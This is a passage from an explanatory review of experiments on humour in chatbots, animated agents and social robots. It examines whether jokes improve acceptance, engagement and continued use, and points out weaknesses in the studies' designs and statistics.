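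Viewers then rated how acceptable they found her, from 1 to 5. The researchers also asked the viewers whether they would help train her by writing a sample conversation, and counted the words the volunteers wrote.

| Version | Acceptance | Agreed to help | Average words written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laughing, with pun and joke | 2.9 | 71% | 49.5 |
| Smiling, with pun | 2.8 | 72% | 51.0 |
| Neutral, with pun | 2.8 | 72% | 46.1 |

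None of these differences was statistically significant. With 69 to 102 people per group, the experiment would probably have detected a medium effect of about 0.5, but it could have missed a small one. Viewers' general attitudes mattered far more. People who were comfortable with technology, or with intelligent agents in general, were more likely to accept Mikan, whichever version they saw.

Li and Seaborn say their result casts doubt on whether laughter, jokes, puns and smiles can win over older people at a first meeting. The experiment can't show this for puns, because all three groups heard the same one. It does show that one joke about Windows, told by a laughing woman, added nothing measurable to the pun. The acceptance score also covered things a joke could hardly improve, such as privacy and usability.

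Li and Seaborn mention that older people may enjoy different kinds of humour, but they had no younger group to compare with, and their participants differed from those in the other experiments in several other ways. They watched a video and never spoke to Mikan, and 96 per cent had never used an animated agent before. Mikan described herself as able to read, chat, shop and play baseball, and the researchers suspect that such a broad list of services doesn't lend itself to humour. Any of these could have affected the result more than being 70.

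A joke in an introduction also has less context to draw on than one told later. Any humour in the line about the mirror comes from the participant having just thought about the mirror. Mikan had no information about her viewers, so her jokes could only be about her own name and computers in general.

Jokes don't necessarily work better when people have known an agent for longer. *Using Relational Agents to Promote Exercise and Sun Protection* reports interviews with 34 people who had completed a programme with an animated health coach that told jokes throughout. Eleven of them remembered the jokes as funny and 8 remembered some of them that way, but 13 could not remember either way, while 30 recalled that the coach's expressions and gestures were like a person's. The programme had no joke-free version for comparison, so the jokes may still have helped at the time.

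### Whether the user finds it funny

Most of these researchers compared agents that tried to be funny with agents that didn't, but a user's response depends on whether they find the jokes funny. Khooshabeh, McCall and colleagues examined this in *Does it matter if a computer jokes?* (2011), using another survival exercise, set on the Moon. An agent called Bradley gave advice such as "We need oxygen, especially if someone farts!" People who found the joking Bradley unfunny were less likely to follow his suggestions.

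Khooshabeh and colleagues did not control who found Bradley funny. Someone who already dislikes an agent will probably ignore its advice and dislike its jokes, so the jokes may not be why they ignore the advice. Kulms and colleagues also point out that many people who met the serious Bradley found him funny, so the two versions differed less than Khooshabeh's team had intended.

The same thing happened in the gift shop, to a lesser degree. In a trial run, people rated the humorous greeting 5.2 out of 7 for funniness, and the neutral one still got 3.6. Perhaps any cheerful greeting from a chatbot amuses some people. The questions can also blur the difference between agents that joke and agents that don't. Kulms and colleagues measured humour by asking whether the character was funny and witty, but also whether it was entertaining, creative and playful. A lively agent could score well on the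 last three without telling a joke.

Their results show a pattern like Bradley's. Players who found the character funnier were in a better mood after the game, but players given the joking character were not. Either players' mood improves only if they enjoy the jokes, or people in a good mood find things funnier. Morkes's unfunny jokes suggest that trying to be funny does little by itself to make people like an agent. This is better evidence because the researchers chose who got those jokes.

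Li and Seaborn did not ask viewers whether the Windows joke was funny. Eight members of their laboratory had checked beforehand that Mikan's three expressions were distinguishable, but the researchers had translated the joke from an English collection, and viewers may not have found it funny. If so, the experiment would be closer to Morkes's unfunny version than to his successful one, and the two results would not conflict.

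### How dull is the serious version?

A joking agent can also look good because of the agent it is compared with. The serious tour guide gave neutral answers and the serious partner in the desert left out the quips, and neither offered anything in place of the jokes. People may prefer a joking agent to a flat one like these simply because it shows some personality.

Ceha and colleagues were more careful about this. They had 58 people spend about 40 minutes teaching an agent called Sigma to classify rocks. In every version, Sigma was curious and enthusiastic and wrote "haha". After each exchange, it had an 80 per cent chance of adding a remark, which was a joke about rocks in one version, a joke at its own expense in another, and a plain comment such as "Haha I'm enjoying this topic a lot" in the third. Freelance writers supplied the jokes, and a separate group sorted them by type to check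 that they came across as intended.

With this livelier comparison, friendly jokes still increased people's motivation and effort in teaching Sigma. Jokes at Sigma's own expense increased effort but made the task less enjoyable. So jokes can affect how people feel about the task in ways that general cheerfulness does not, and the effect depends on the kind of joke.

Language models make it harder to choose what to compare a joking chatbot with, because an ordinary model is already friendly and talkative. In their film-recommendation experiment with 172 people, Dregger and colleagues therefore compared their joking chatbots with both a chatbot told to be serious and GPT-4o with no personality instructions. Developers today would mostly want to know about the second comparison, because they can use the ordinary model rather than one told to be serious.

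### Jokes as one human-like cue among others

Jokes may improve people's view of a chatbot partly by making it seem more human. In *The influence of chatbot humour on consumer evaluations of services*, Shin, Bunosso and Levine ran three customer-service experiments and found that humour made customers more satisfied with a chatbot but not with a human agent, who already seems human. They attribute the gain to customers finding the joking chatbot more human-like and therefore finding the conversation more interesting.

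The machine benefited and the person did not, which the usual argument for joking machines does not predict. In Morkes's results, by contrast, jokes also helped the partner that participants believed was human. The setting may explain the difference, since a customer who wants a refund has less use for a charming partner than someone imagining being stranded in a desert.

People seem to associate good jokes with human authors. In *Perceptions of AI engaging in human expression*, participants rated unlabelled jokes and guessed whether a person or an AI had written each one. They tended to credit the funniest to people and the least funny to AI, regardless of the actual source. So a weak joke might make a chatbot seem more mechanical than no joke would. And if much of the benefit of joking comes from seeming human, it could be smaller for current language models, which seem fairly human even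 without jokes.

Humour is only one of many ways to make a chatbot seem human. In the gift shop experiment, both versions of the chatbot had a friendly robot avatar, a typing symbol and a two-second pause between messages, and the joke was added to these. Klein (2025), in *The effects of human-like social cues on social responses*, pools research on such cues in text chatbots. An average across many cues helps in judging whether human-likeness is useful in general, but it can't show the effect of jokes, which can fail in a way that a typing symbol can't. The meta-analysis by Qin et al. (2025) has a similar limitation because it looks at how well health chatbots communicate, which is much broader than joking.

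*Vibe Check* (2025) had people do tasks with language-model agents that expressed a low, medium or high degree of personality. They liked the medium agent most and thought it the most intelligent. The same may be true of joking, in that people may prefer an agent that jokes occasionally to one that jokes constantly. Morkes, Kulms and Ceha and their colleagues could not have detected this, because each of them tested jokes at a single rate.

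## Does a joke work better from a robot with a body?

A text chatbot has only words to tell a joke with, and an animated character adds a face on a screen. A robot in the room can also look at the listener, pause before the punch line, wave its arms and laugh. Sjöbergh and Araki found that people enjoyed jokes more from a robot than on paper, which suggests that this kind of delivery helps, but the gain was statistically significant for only two of the ten jokes they tested on 60 people. Jokes that did well on paper also tended to do well from the robot, so its delivery did not make up for a weak joke. The robot also told the jokes aloud, so the gain may have come from hearing a voice rather than from the robot's body.

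### Twelve experiments

*Humor at first sight* (Oliveira, 2023), a doctoral thesis, includes a review, first published in 2021, of research on joking robots. The reviewers found 431 records published between 2000 and August 2020, but only 12 reported experiments in which people met a social robot, in person or on video, and the researchers varied its humour. The reviewers concluded that humour seems to improve how people see a robot and how much they enjoy dealing with it, but that the studies were too limited to settle the question.

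That cautious conclusion slightly overstates the evidence on liking. Five of the experiments compared a robot that joked with one that did not and asked people how much they liked it. Two found that people liked the joking robot more, and the other three found no reliable difference. In one of the two that found a gain, jokes at the start or between tasks also made the meeting less awkward, but people were no keener to meet a robot again.

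Most of the experiments were small. One online study supplied 548 of the roughly 1,100 participants, and all but one of the others had between 22 and 61. Most participants were young adults. Many researchers wrote their own questionnaires, and some didn't check whether the jokes were funny when read, so if joking had no effect, the reason could be that it doesn't help robots or that the jokes were bad. Researchers also used "type of humour" to mean the topic of a joke, the way the robot delivered it or whether it arose from the conversation, which makes their results hard to combine. In most of the experiments the jokes were the whole point of the meeting, whereas people usually joke while doing something else.

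Results were better overall when people met the robot in person than when they watched it on video. The robot's physical presence may explain this, but the live and video experiments also used different robots, jokes and questions. A fairer test would have the same robot tell the same jokes to some people in person and to others on video.

### Olivia and Cynthia

In *Making Social Robots More Attractive*, Niculescu, van Dijk and colleagues (2013) had 28 people in Singapore talk to two robot receptionists, Olivia and Cynthia, which were the same machine. For Cynthia, the researchers added two pigtails and a pink band to its fabric hair and lowered the pitch of its voice. They intended Olivia to seem livelier and more outgoing. A hidden operator played the replies.

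In one pair of conversations, each robot arranged appointments and gave directions without joking. In another pair, each described the building's amenities, and Olivia told two jokes. It said it preferred mosquitoes to flies because "mosquito can fly, but fly cannot mosquito". When a visitor asked whether the canteen had chicken feet, a Chinese delicacy, it said it couldn't tell because they had their shoes on. About four in five participants smiled or laughed.

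Olivia got better ratings than Cynthia on many questions whether or not it joked. In the conversations with jokes, people also found Olivia's way of speaking more appealing, enjoyed the task more and thought its personality stronger and more emotional. The researchers credited these differences to humour because they didn't appear in the conversations without jokes.

This design can't separate humour from pitch, because the robot never joked in the low voice and always joked when it described the amenities in the high voice. The researchers' reasoning works only if a high voice has the same effect whatever the robot is talking about. A lively voice might suit a description of a swimming pool better than a list of appointments, and that alone could produce the pattern they found. Niculescu and colleagues accept that they can't attribute the results entirely to humour, and they planned a further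 experiment at a constant pitch.

Their liking ratings don't show a benefit from the jokes either. Without jokes, people liked Olivia significantly more than Cynthia, with a median rating of 5 against 4 out of 7. With jokes, the medians were still 5 and 4, but the difference was no longer significant. Some participants asked for another kind of humour or none at all.

The researchers had made up the robot's recommendation of stall number 4 for its chicken feet, and more than half of the participants came back to complain that the stall didn't sell any. The joke about shoes had evidently not stopped people from taking the robot's directions seriously, which may reassure designers who worry that a joking machine loses authority.

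### The same joke from a person and from a robot

Tay, Low and colleagues (2016), in *Types of humor that robots can play*, had an actor perform a set of jokes and had NAO, a small humanoid robot common in this research, copy the performance. Fifty-eight students watched recordings of either the actor or the robot. Those who watched the actor found jokes about sex and the human condition funnier. Scientific American's *Scientists Are Teaching Robots to Laugh* puts the robot about half a point behind on a scale of 1 to 7. But those who watched the robot were less disgusted by racist and sexist jokes, perhaps because they didn't think a robot could mean them.

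Half a point is a small gap, given that a plastic robot was imitating an actor whose material suited a human and whose delivery suited a human face. A robot might do better with jokes about being a robot, but according to *Not Human, Funnier* (2026), there is almost no research on machines that joke about themselves. The gap may also shrink as people get used to robot performers. *A funny companion* (2025) cites evidence that people appreciate AI-generated humour more after repeated exposure.

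Tay and colleagues also found that viewers who thought the robot was funnier felt more social presence, and that this in turn made the robot more attractive as company. These links are between ratings by the same people, so a viewer who was charmed by the little robot from the start might have given it high marks for everything, including its jokes.

In *Robot Comedy Lab*, Katevas, Healey and Harris (2015) had a robot comedian perform to live audiences on the same bill as a human comedian and a human compère, who introduced the acts. Their measure of how happy each audience member looked averaged 45.6 per cent for the human comedian, 42.6 for the robot and 38.2 for the compère. Only the difference between the two humans was statistically significant. The researchers had not planned to compare the performers and call the comparison problematic in some respects. Still, the audiences did not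 obviously enjoy the robot less than the human performers.

### Timing, gesture and shared laughter

Comedians let a laugh die down before they go on. Hayashi and colleagues designed a pair of robots to do the same while performing *manzai*, a Japanese form of comic dialogue. Weber, Ritschel and colleagues (2018) explain in *How to shape the humor of a robot* that a sound meter sorted the audience's noise into three levels, from an outburst of laughter to cooling down, and the robots adjusted their speech and movement to match. Ushijima, Satake and Kanda (2024) report in *Predicting humor effectiveness of robots for human line cutting* that the robots got better ratings than amateur human performers for presence and overall impression.

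Conversation leaves less room for delay. Khiet Truong, a computer scientist at the University of Twente, told Scientific American that people respond to an inviting laugh within half a second on average. Robots that run on language models can be much slower. For *Existential Crisis*, Medgyesy, Galas and colleagues (2025) connected a NAO robot to Meta's Llama 3 model and had it ask 12 students health questions. The system waited for 1.5 seconds of quiet before it treated an answer as finished, then had to transcribe the answer and write a joke about it. People notice pauses of more than 0.7 seconds in ordinary talk, and the researchers report some long, awkward silences.

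The students preferred the joking version. Their enthusiasm averaged 4.0 out of 5 after it and 2.25 after a serious version. But the serious robot asked its questions one after another and never responded to the answers, and students compared it to filling in a form. A robot that gave almost any friendly response might have done better. One student also reacted badly when the joking robot called them a potato, and others thought jokes had no place in a medical interview.

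Some jokes need a body. In one experiment that Oliveira reviews, people asked a wheeled robot for crisps and it handed them a box with a paper snake inside. It also pulled away an object they were reaching for, and danced. The 32 participants found it more likeable than a serious robot and more likely to cheer someone up. They also found it a little more annoying and patronising, and less reliable, though both robots scored low on annoyance.

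A robot can also use its body to show that a remark is meant as a joke. Oliveira describes an experiment in which a NAO told 49 people both set-piece jokes and jokes that arose from the conversation. People were more likely to ignore the conversational jokes, which they may not have noticed. Olivia laughed after its own jokes, which probably helped people recognise them.

In *Elements of humor*, Mirnig, Stollnberger and colleagues (2017) tested some of these signals one at a time. They showed people a video of a NAO robot that knocked over a glass of water and then made a spoken joke, reacted with a comic movement, laughed or stayed neutral. Viewers found no version significantly funnier than the others. The researchers suggest that humour works only when several signals combine. That may be right, but the experiment doesn't test it, because each version used one kind of reaction. Ushijima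 and colleagues cite another study in which a joke improved people's ratings of a robot that had made a mistake, as long as the mistake wasn't serious.

Laughter from others, including machines, can make a joke seem funnier. In a second experiment, Sjöbergh and Araki added a robot that reacted to the first robot's jokes. People found the jokes funnier when the second robot laughed or booed than when it did nothing. Stadler, Stollnberger and colleagues (2016), in *Robot humor*, also used two robots, to compare a robot laughing at itself with one robot laughing at the other.

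None of the 12 reviewed experiments had a robot joke with several people at once, although people laugh much more in company than alone. Oliveira later designed a comic card game for people to play with social robots, and recorded the players' behaviour, heart activity and enjoyment. The game makes joking part of something people are already doing, which most of the older experiments did not. An earlier online study for Oliveira's thesis examined whether people see a joking robot differently when its style of humour matches their own.

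### ChatGPT's jokes in a business class

Buchem, Bäcker and colleagues (2024), in *Humour in Educational Robots*, had a NAO robot lead a practice project meeting for business students in Berlin. They asked ChatGPT for jokes and witty remarks and used 12 of its 20 answers. One was that project teams love the beach because they can "always count on a good stand-up", which is also the name for a short daily meeting. They excluded puns and sarcasm because the meeting was in English, a foreign language for the students. Fifteen students met the joking robot, and another 15 met a neutral one in a different room.

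Seven of the 15 students with the joking robot rated it as clearly humorous, and none of the students with the non-joking robot did. On scales from 1 to 5, the joking robot scored slightly higher for competence (3.24 against 3.07) and for the learning experience (3.20 against 3.03), and slightly lower for how well it ran the meeting (2.59 against 2.73). None of these three differences was statistically significant.

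With 15 people per group, this experiment could reliably detect only standardised differences of about 1 or more, so it could have missed a medium effect of the jokes. Each group also shared a single meeting, so a bad start would have affected all 15 students, and the experiment in effect compared one meeting with another. However, 28 of the 30 students had met a NAO before, so novelty affected the results less than in most robot experiments.

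### Learning from smiles and laughter

A robot that can see and hear its audience can learn which jokes to tell. *The Theater Stage as Laboratory* (2025) describes an early example, in which Heather Knight put a NAO robot on stage with jokes written by people. Cameras tracked the audience's reaction to each line, and the robot used that reaction to choose the next joke.

Weber and colleagues wanted a robot to learn one person's taste without asking questions. They used *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error which *action* brings the most *reward* in each *state*.

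The state is the listener's current amusement, given as the probability that they are smiling, which software estimates from video, and the probability that they are laughing, estimated from sound. The robot can make a noise, pull a face, tell one of three types of joke, or combine a face with a noise or a joke. It chooses only the category, then picks an item at random from a stock of 108 jokes, 19 faces and 23 noises, so that it doesn't keep repeating one joke.

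The reward is how much the listener smiles and laughs, averaged from the punch line to the end of the action, because people's reactions usually peak just after the punch line:

reward = ½ × (average smile) + ½ × (average laughter)

For each category, the robot stores two weights and uses them to estimate how well that category would go down with the listener in their present state:

estimate = w₁ × smile + w₂ × laughter

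The robot tries every category once. After that, it chooses the category with the highest estimate nine times out of ten and a random one the rest of the time, to keep testing the others. It adjusts the weights after each action. Suppose that a listener's smile is at 0.4 and their laughter at 0.1, and that both weights for one type of joke are 0.5, which gives an estimate of 0.25. The robot tells the joke, and the listener's smile averages 0.7 and their laughter 0.6, which gives a reward of 0.65. The reward is higher than the estimate, so the robot raises both weights. It raises the smile weight four times as much because the smile was four times as strong as the laughter when the robot chose the joke. The full method also allows for the rewards that later jokes might bring.

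This formula works badly for a listener whose face shows little expression. If both numbers are close to zero, every estimate is also close to zero, and the robot can hardly tell its options apart. The robot also learns little from what happens next, because the size of each adjustment depends on the same two numbers. Polite laughter causes the opposite problem by rewarding jokes that the listener did not enjoy.

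In a study with 24 people, Weber and colleagues compared the learning robot with one that did not learn, and reported that learning significantly improved its joke-telling. According to Oliveira's review, the personalised jokes made no difference to how amused people said they were. Both findings can be true if the robot drew more smiles without people feeling more entertained. Weber and colleagues also found that first impressions lasted, so a robot has to learn quickly, before the listener decides it isn't funny.

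At five jokes a day, a robot in a home would use up the stock of 108 in about three weeks. Ritschel, Kiderle and colleagues (2020), from the same laboratory, avoided this limit by having the robot generate its own jokes and tell them with a suitable tone of voice and gestures. The robot learned how to deliver a joke from the listener's reactions.

### A robot that jokes with queue-jumpers

Ushijima and colleagues used jokes to try to help a security robot stop people pushing into a queue. People often disobey robots. In an earlier study by other researchers, about half of 160 people ignored a robot that asked them to stop using their phones while walking.

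The system chooses a joke to suit the offender. The researchers built it in four steps:

1. They paid 100 professional writers for humorous lines that a robot could say to a queue-jumper, and collected 500.
2. They paired each line with 26 simulated scenes of a queue at an exhibition, which made 13,000 combinations. People imagined being the queue-jumper and rated each combination from 1 to 7 for how likely it was to stop them and how uncomfortable it made them feel.
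3. They trained one program to predict the discomfort and a second to predict the effect, using the predicted discomfort as one of its inputs.
4. When someone pushes in, the system scores all 500 lines for that scene and picks one of the best five at random.

Discomfort matters because a remark can be clever and still make people angry. "Look closely! A line is forming" got full marks in one scene, while "Sorry, these customers are not sorted by how soon they will die" scored 2.33. Scores also depended on the scene. A remark asking the offender to set a good example because children were watching scored 6 when addressed to a woman on her own and 4 when addressed to a boy. The program's predictions were fairly rough, with a squared error only about 13 per cent lower than it would have had by predicting the average rating every time.

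The researchers then showed 350 people a video in which someone of their own age and sex pushed in after the robot had asked them to queue. Each person watched the robot respond with a joke and with an ordinary request, and rated how likely each response was to put them off. The jokes averaged 5.27 out of 7 and the ordinary requests 4.65, a standardised difference of about 0.4.

The design of the comparison gave the jokes an advantage. The system had picked each joke from a set of 500 to suit the scene, while the ordinary requests were the five that the writers had suggested most often. A serious line chosen with the same care might have done as well. The robot in the video had also asked politely once before, so an ordinary request mostly repeated something that had just failed.

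People may also behave differently in a real queue than they say they would. Ushijima and colleagues argue that a proper test there isn't feasible, partly because people are less likely to push in when they know someone is recording them. When they put a robot in charge of a queue at a real event, it met fewer than one queue-jumper a day.

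## Does humour keep people talking?

People can enjoy a chatbot's jokes and rate it highly but never use it again. To learn whether humour keeps people talking, researchers have to let them leave and count how many do. Most experiments instead ask people whether they would like to continue, because adding a question to a questionnaire is much easier. The answers are some evidence, but people who say yes may not actually keep talking.

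### "Do you want to continue?"

The Hokkaido researchers tried both approaches in two experiments with 13 students each. In 2009, Dybala and colleagues had students chat about anything they liked with a plain chatbot and with a version that put a pun in every third reply. Eleven of the 13 thought the joking version was better. Asked on a five-point scale whether they wanted to continue the dialogue, the students gave the joking version an average of 3.68 and the plain one 2.62.

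The researchers report a one-sided p-value of 0.033 for that gap. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the jokes had no effect, and a one-sided p-value counts only differences in the direction the researchers predicted. Counting both directions doubles it to 0.066, which is above the conventional threshold of 0.05. The one-sided test is defensible because the researchers expected the puns to help, but puns can also drive people away, and a developer would want to know that.

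The plain version was also a weak comparison. It searched the web for words associated with the user's sentence and fitted them into a template. When a user asked what food it liked, it answered, "Well, food tastes good." Each pun replaced a reply like that one, so the students might have welcomed almost any change.

Dybala and colleagues also ran their emotion detector, ML-Ask, over the conversations. Three quarters of the emotions that students expressed to the plain chatbot were negative and agitated, such as anger, compared with 22 per cent for the joking one. The researchers treat emotion as a sign of engagement because, when they showed people two conversations between humans, nearly everyone picked the same one as more emotional and more engaged, but two conversations are weak evidence. Among the students, the correlation between how emotional their messages were and how much they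 wanted to continue was only 0.22, which could easily be chance in a group this small. The puns seem to have improved the students' mood, but mood was a poor predictor of whether they wanted to continue.

In the 2010 experiment by Dybala and colleagues, the chatbot asked students after ten turns whether they wanted to go on, and those who said yes got five more turns. The researchers also replaced their plain chatbot, which could send more than a hundred search queries for a single reply. Search engines had blocked it as a spammer, making it freeze mid-conversation. The new one was more reliable but not obviously better company. If a user mentioned a cold drink in the fridge, it might reply, "If you mean cold juice, I have just drunk it!"

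Five students chose to continue with the joking agent and two with the plain one. Nobody continued only with the plain agent, so the 13 students divide as follows:

| Continued with | Students |
|---|---|
| Both agents | 2 |
| Only the joking agent | 3 |
| Only the plain agent | 0 |
| Neither agent | 8 |

The researchers point out that the joking agent kept more than twice as many people. However, the ten students who made the same choice both times reveal nothing about the difference between the agents, so the comparison rests on the other three. If the puns had no effect, each of those three was as likely to favour the plain agent as the joking one, like a coin toss. The chance that all three favoured the joking agent is

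½ × ½ × ½ = 1/8

The two-sided p-value also includes an equally lopsided result in the other direction, so it is 2 × 1/8 = 0.25. Luck alone would produce a result this lopsided one time in four. Three students could not have given a smaller p-value. A p-value below 0.05 would have required at least six students who continued with only one of the agents, all choosing the same one (2 × 1/64 = 0.03).

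The students' answers favoured the joking agent more than their behaviour did. Nine of the 13 said they would choose it if they had to make friends with one of the agents, but at least four of those nine had just turned down five more turns with it. The question made students pick one, so they may have found both agents dull and chosen the less dull one. On average, the students rated the joking agent's conversation 2.69 out of 5 for interest and the plain agent's 2.08, both below the middle of the scale. If the students had chosen at random, a split at least as uneven as nine to four would occur about one time in four.

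The puns had a clearer effect on the students' feelings. The researchers asked them to describe how they felt about each agent and counted the emotions they named. The students named 5 positive and 14 negative emotions for the plain agent, and 15 positive and 7 negative for the joking agent. Two students said the joking agent hadn't used any humour, but it had attempted only one pun with each of them, compared with an average of 3.38 per conversation.

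### Engagement on a questionnaire

In the gift shop experiment, the humorous greeting raised engagement by 0.74 points on a 7-point scale, a standardised difference of about 0.55. Lekaviciute and colleagues measured engagement with three statements about whether the conversation made people feel curious, drawn in and involved. But participants typed only one reply, so they couldn't choose whether to keep talking.

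Lekaviciute and colleagues also conclude that a humorous greeting makes people more willing to hand over their contact details. The chatbot never asked for any, but participants rated how likely they were to leave an email address, and the humorous greeting raised that rating by 0.58 points out of 7. This method was sensible, since few people would give their real address to an invented shop that offered them nothing in return, but it is easier to say you would leave an address than to do it.

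Their explanation is that the joke increased engagement, which in turn made people feel attached to the chatbot and willing to leave an address. Humour and engagement together accounted for 68 per cent of the variation in attachment, but that figure may be high partly because the questions about engagement and attachment are so similar. Someone who agrees that they felt involved in the conversation will probably also agree, on the same questionnaire, that they felt connected to the chatbot. The two scores may largely measure one feeling, and if so, the analysis can't show that one causes the other.

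In *Can a Funny Chatbot Make a Difference?*, Sun, Teljeur and colleagues (2024) tested humour over a longer period, in an experiment on walking. They divided 66 people, mostly students, into three groups. One talked to a joking chatbot on the messaging app Telegram, one talked to a serious chatbot, and one had no chatbot. People in the two chatbot groups had five conversations over ten days about techniques such as setting goals and celebrating small wins.

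The researchers wrote the serious version first and then had GPT-4 rewrite its lines with friendly humour. When users missed their goal, the serious chatbot asked whether the number of steps had been too high, while the joking one asked if their feet were "on strike demanding higher wages". Only the joking chatbot told users fun facts.

| Average over the ten days | Joking chatbot | Serious chatbot | No chatbot |
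|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per day | 8,349 | 6,210 | 6,466 |
| Engagement (out of 50) | 35.3 | 31.6 | – |
| Motivation to exercise (out of 55) | 44.5 | 43.8 | 43.7 |

People with the joking chatbot walked significantly more than people with the serious chatbot or no chatbot, and those with the serious chatbot walked no more than those with none. Engagement was also significantly higher with the joking chatbot, but motivation was not.

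About 2,000 extra steps a day is a large effect to attribute to jokes. Daily steps varied about twice as much in the joking group as in the serious one, and with roughly 22 people per group, a few keen walkers could explain much of the gap. The joking group also walked more than it had in the week before the study, while the other groups did not, which is somewhat reassuring. The fun facts could be another reason for the gap, because people may have liked learning something.

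Sun and colleagues then tested whether engagement explained the extra steps. This kind of *mediation analysis* splits the difference between two groups into the part that goes along with a third measure, here engagement, and the part that doesn't:

718 steps (through engagement) + 1,468 steps (everything else) = 2,186 steps

By the researchers' own estimate, engagement accounts for only a third of the extra steps, but they concluded that it fully explained the effect because the 718 steps were statistically significant and the 1,468 were not. The 1,468 missed significance because the estimate was very uncertain, with a plausible range from about −150 to 3,000 steps, and that doesn't show the remaining effect is zero. It is also unclear whether engagement led people to walk more or walking more made them feel more engaged. People filled in the engagement questions at nine in the evening, and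 someone who had walked a long way that day may have felt more warmly about the chatbot that suggested it.

This study also relied on people's own reports of engagement, using questionnaire statements such as "I would like to continue working with the chatbot". The researchers fixed the number of conversations in advance and sent reminders every second day, so people in both groups had the same reasons to come back. The experiment is decent evidence that a joking chatbot can be more welcome than a serious one for ten days, and possibly that it can get people out of the house. It doesn't show whether people would have opened the chatbot without a reminder.

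### Higher ratings, similar use

If people act on what they say, features that raise a chatbot's ratings should also raise its use. Qin, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of Communication Competence in AI Conversational Agents for Health*, pooled experiments that allow a comparison. They looked for anything that made a health chatbot a better conversationalist and found eleven strategies in 31 experiments:

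- empathetic responses, by far the most common, in 18 experiments
- self-disclosure, where the chatbot talks about itself
- referring back to what the user has said
- small talk
- social etiquette, such as greetings and thanks
- explanations
- humour
- emotional expressiveness, for example through emojis
- personalised advice
- open-ended questions
- partnership, meaning that the chatbot stresses shared understanding and asks for consent before moving on

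Twenty-five of the experiments, with 4,525 participants, had suitable control groups and enough data to combine. The strategies improved people's evaluations of the chatbot by a standardised difference of 0.45 (plausible range 0.24 to 0.66). For use of the chatbot, the difference was 0.11 (−0.05 to 0.26), so the strategies may have had no effect on use.

The real gap could be even wider, because Qin and colleagues' measure of use included people's stated intention to use a chatbot and how much they told it about themselves. The 0.11 therefore only partly reflects what people did. The reviewers also rated only one of the 25 studies as having a low risk of bias, with 13 raising some concerns and 11 at high risk.

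Only three of the 31 experiments used humour, and two of those combined it with other strategies. One added funny animated images, empathetic replies and emojis to a chatbot. In another, the chatbot told a joke at the end of each session and made fun of itself, but it also made small talk and remembered earlier conversations. In the third, a voice assistant told jokes, and humour was the only strategy. Qin and colleagues say there were too few experiments to compare humour with the other strategies.

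Still, jokes are probably not an exception. People open a health chatbot when they have a health question, and a pleasant manner doesn't give them more questions. Enjoyment could have more effect on how much people use a companion system, but a review of health chatbots can't show whether it does.

### When the user makes the joke

Users also joke with their devices without encouragement. Shani, Libov and colleagues (2021), in *Alexa, What Do You Do for Fun?*, studied playful requests to Amazon's voice assistant. They started with 400 shopping queries that annotators had marked as playful, then searched a week of Alexa traffic for more than 1,400 patterns of playful request, such as orders for absurd quantities.

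They sorted the playful requests by three old theories of why people laugh. Some requests broke taboos, like orders for a bag of poop, which fits the theory that laughter releases tension. Others were incongruous, like asking Alexa to turn off the moon or order a ketchup bottle 80 feet tall. A third group let the user feel superior to the machine. A person who asks "Can you find Nemo?" knows the question refers to a film, and may enjoy it when the assistant misses the reference. The most common kind of playful request treated Alexa as a person, with questions like "Are you afraid of the dark?"

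Such requests are a tiny part of Alexa's traffic, since most people want a timer or some music. But they suggest that some users would like to joke with an assistant, so the researchers tested what happens when it plays along. They invited 101 people to try a supposedly new assistant called Shirley, and gave each of them half an hour to ask it questions by voice message. For half of them, Shirley was just Alexa. For the others, a program detected when a question treated Shirley as a person, and if Alexa had no prewritten answer, a hidden researcher wrote one. For example, when somebody asked about going to the beach, Shirley replied that sand and water were bad for its complexion.

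| Rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | Playful Shirley | Plain Alexa | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.007 |
| Enjoyment | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.052 |
| Would recommend | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.063 |

Only the difference in satisfaction was statistically significant. The question closest to future use, whether people would recommend the assistant, showed the smallest gap.

The study contains a small clue about behaviour. Participants asked 1,173 questions in all, and 55.3 per cent came from the group with the playful Shirley, or roughly 13 questions per person compared with 11 for plain Alexa. Shani and colleagues did not test this difference, and each answer took up to two and a half minutes to arrive, which limited how many questions anyone could ask in half an hour. Even so, these question counts come closer to measuring how long people keep talking than anything in the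 greeting or walking experiments.

The playful version was again compared with a weak alternative. About half of plain Alexa's answers came from its ordinary automatic system, which often replies to questions like these with some version of "Sorry, I don't know that". A serious answer that showed Alexa had understood might have pleased people as well. Sixteen annotators, who read the transcripts without knowing which version they came from, scored satisfaction at 0.90 for the playful version and 0.09 for the plain one, a far wider gap than among participants. Participants' ratings also took into account the wait for replies and the times Alexa misheard their accent.

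### After the first few weeks

People may find a chatbot's jokes less amusing over time. Qin and colleagues found a hint of this. The effect of better conversation on use was 0.04 smaller with each later year of publication. They suggest that the novelty may be wearing off as more chatbots become chatty, or that users now expect more. The trend comes from comparing experiments, most published since 2020, that used different chatbots, so it can't show that any individual user grew bored.

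Studies that follow the same people for months give better evidence. The animated health coach in *Using Relational Agents to Promote Exercise and Sun Protection* told jokes throughout a year-long programme. People with the coach looked at an average of 0.142 sessions a week, three times the 0.048 for people who had the same online programme without it. That is still only about seven sessions a year, compared with two or three.

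The jokes probably deserve little of the credit. The coach also told stories, made small talk, praised people who met their goals and emailed anyone who had stayed away for a week. In later interviews with 34 users, 23 said the emails had kept them on track, and 14 said they had logged on the same day or straight after getting one. Only two named talking to the coach as their reason for continuing, while 16 said they wanted to be healthy. Thirteen couldn't recall whether the jokes had been funny, so the jokes probably weren't what brought them back, though they may have forgotten because the interviews took place a year after the programme ended.

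Twelve of the 34 also complained that the coach's conversation was limited and that its answers were sometimes too general or became repetitive. Of the 490 people who had the coach, 216 completed the programme and a follow-up survey. The researchers invited only those 216 to an interview, so they would have missed anyone who left because of the jokes.

Repetition was hard to avoid when people had to write every joke in advance. Sun and colleagues say this is one reason earlier researchers could not study humour over longer periods, and they expect language models to remove the problem. A model that jokes about today's missed walk has new material each day, but it can still fall into habits, as ChatGPT did when it kept returning to the same 25 jokes. Users may tire of a style even when the words change. Some jokes also go out of date. Shani and colleagues note that asking an assistant to order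 a pizza used to be a joke and later became an ordinary request.

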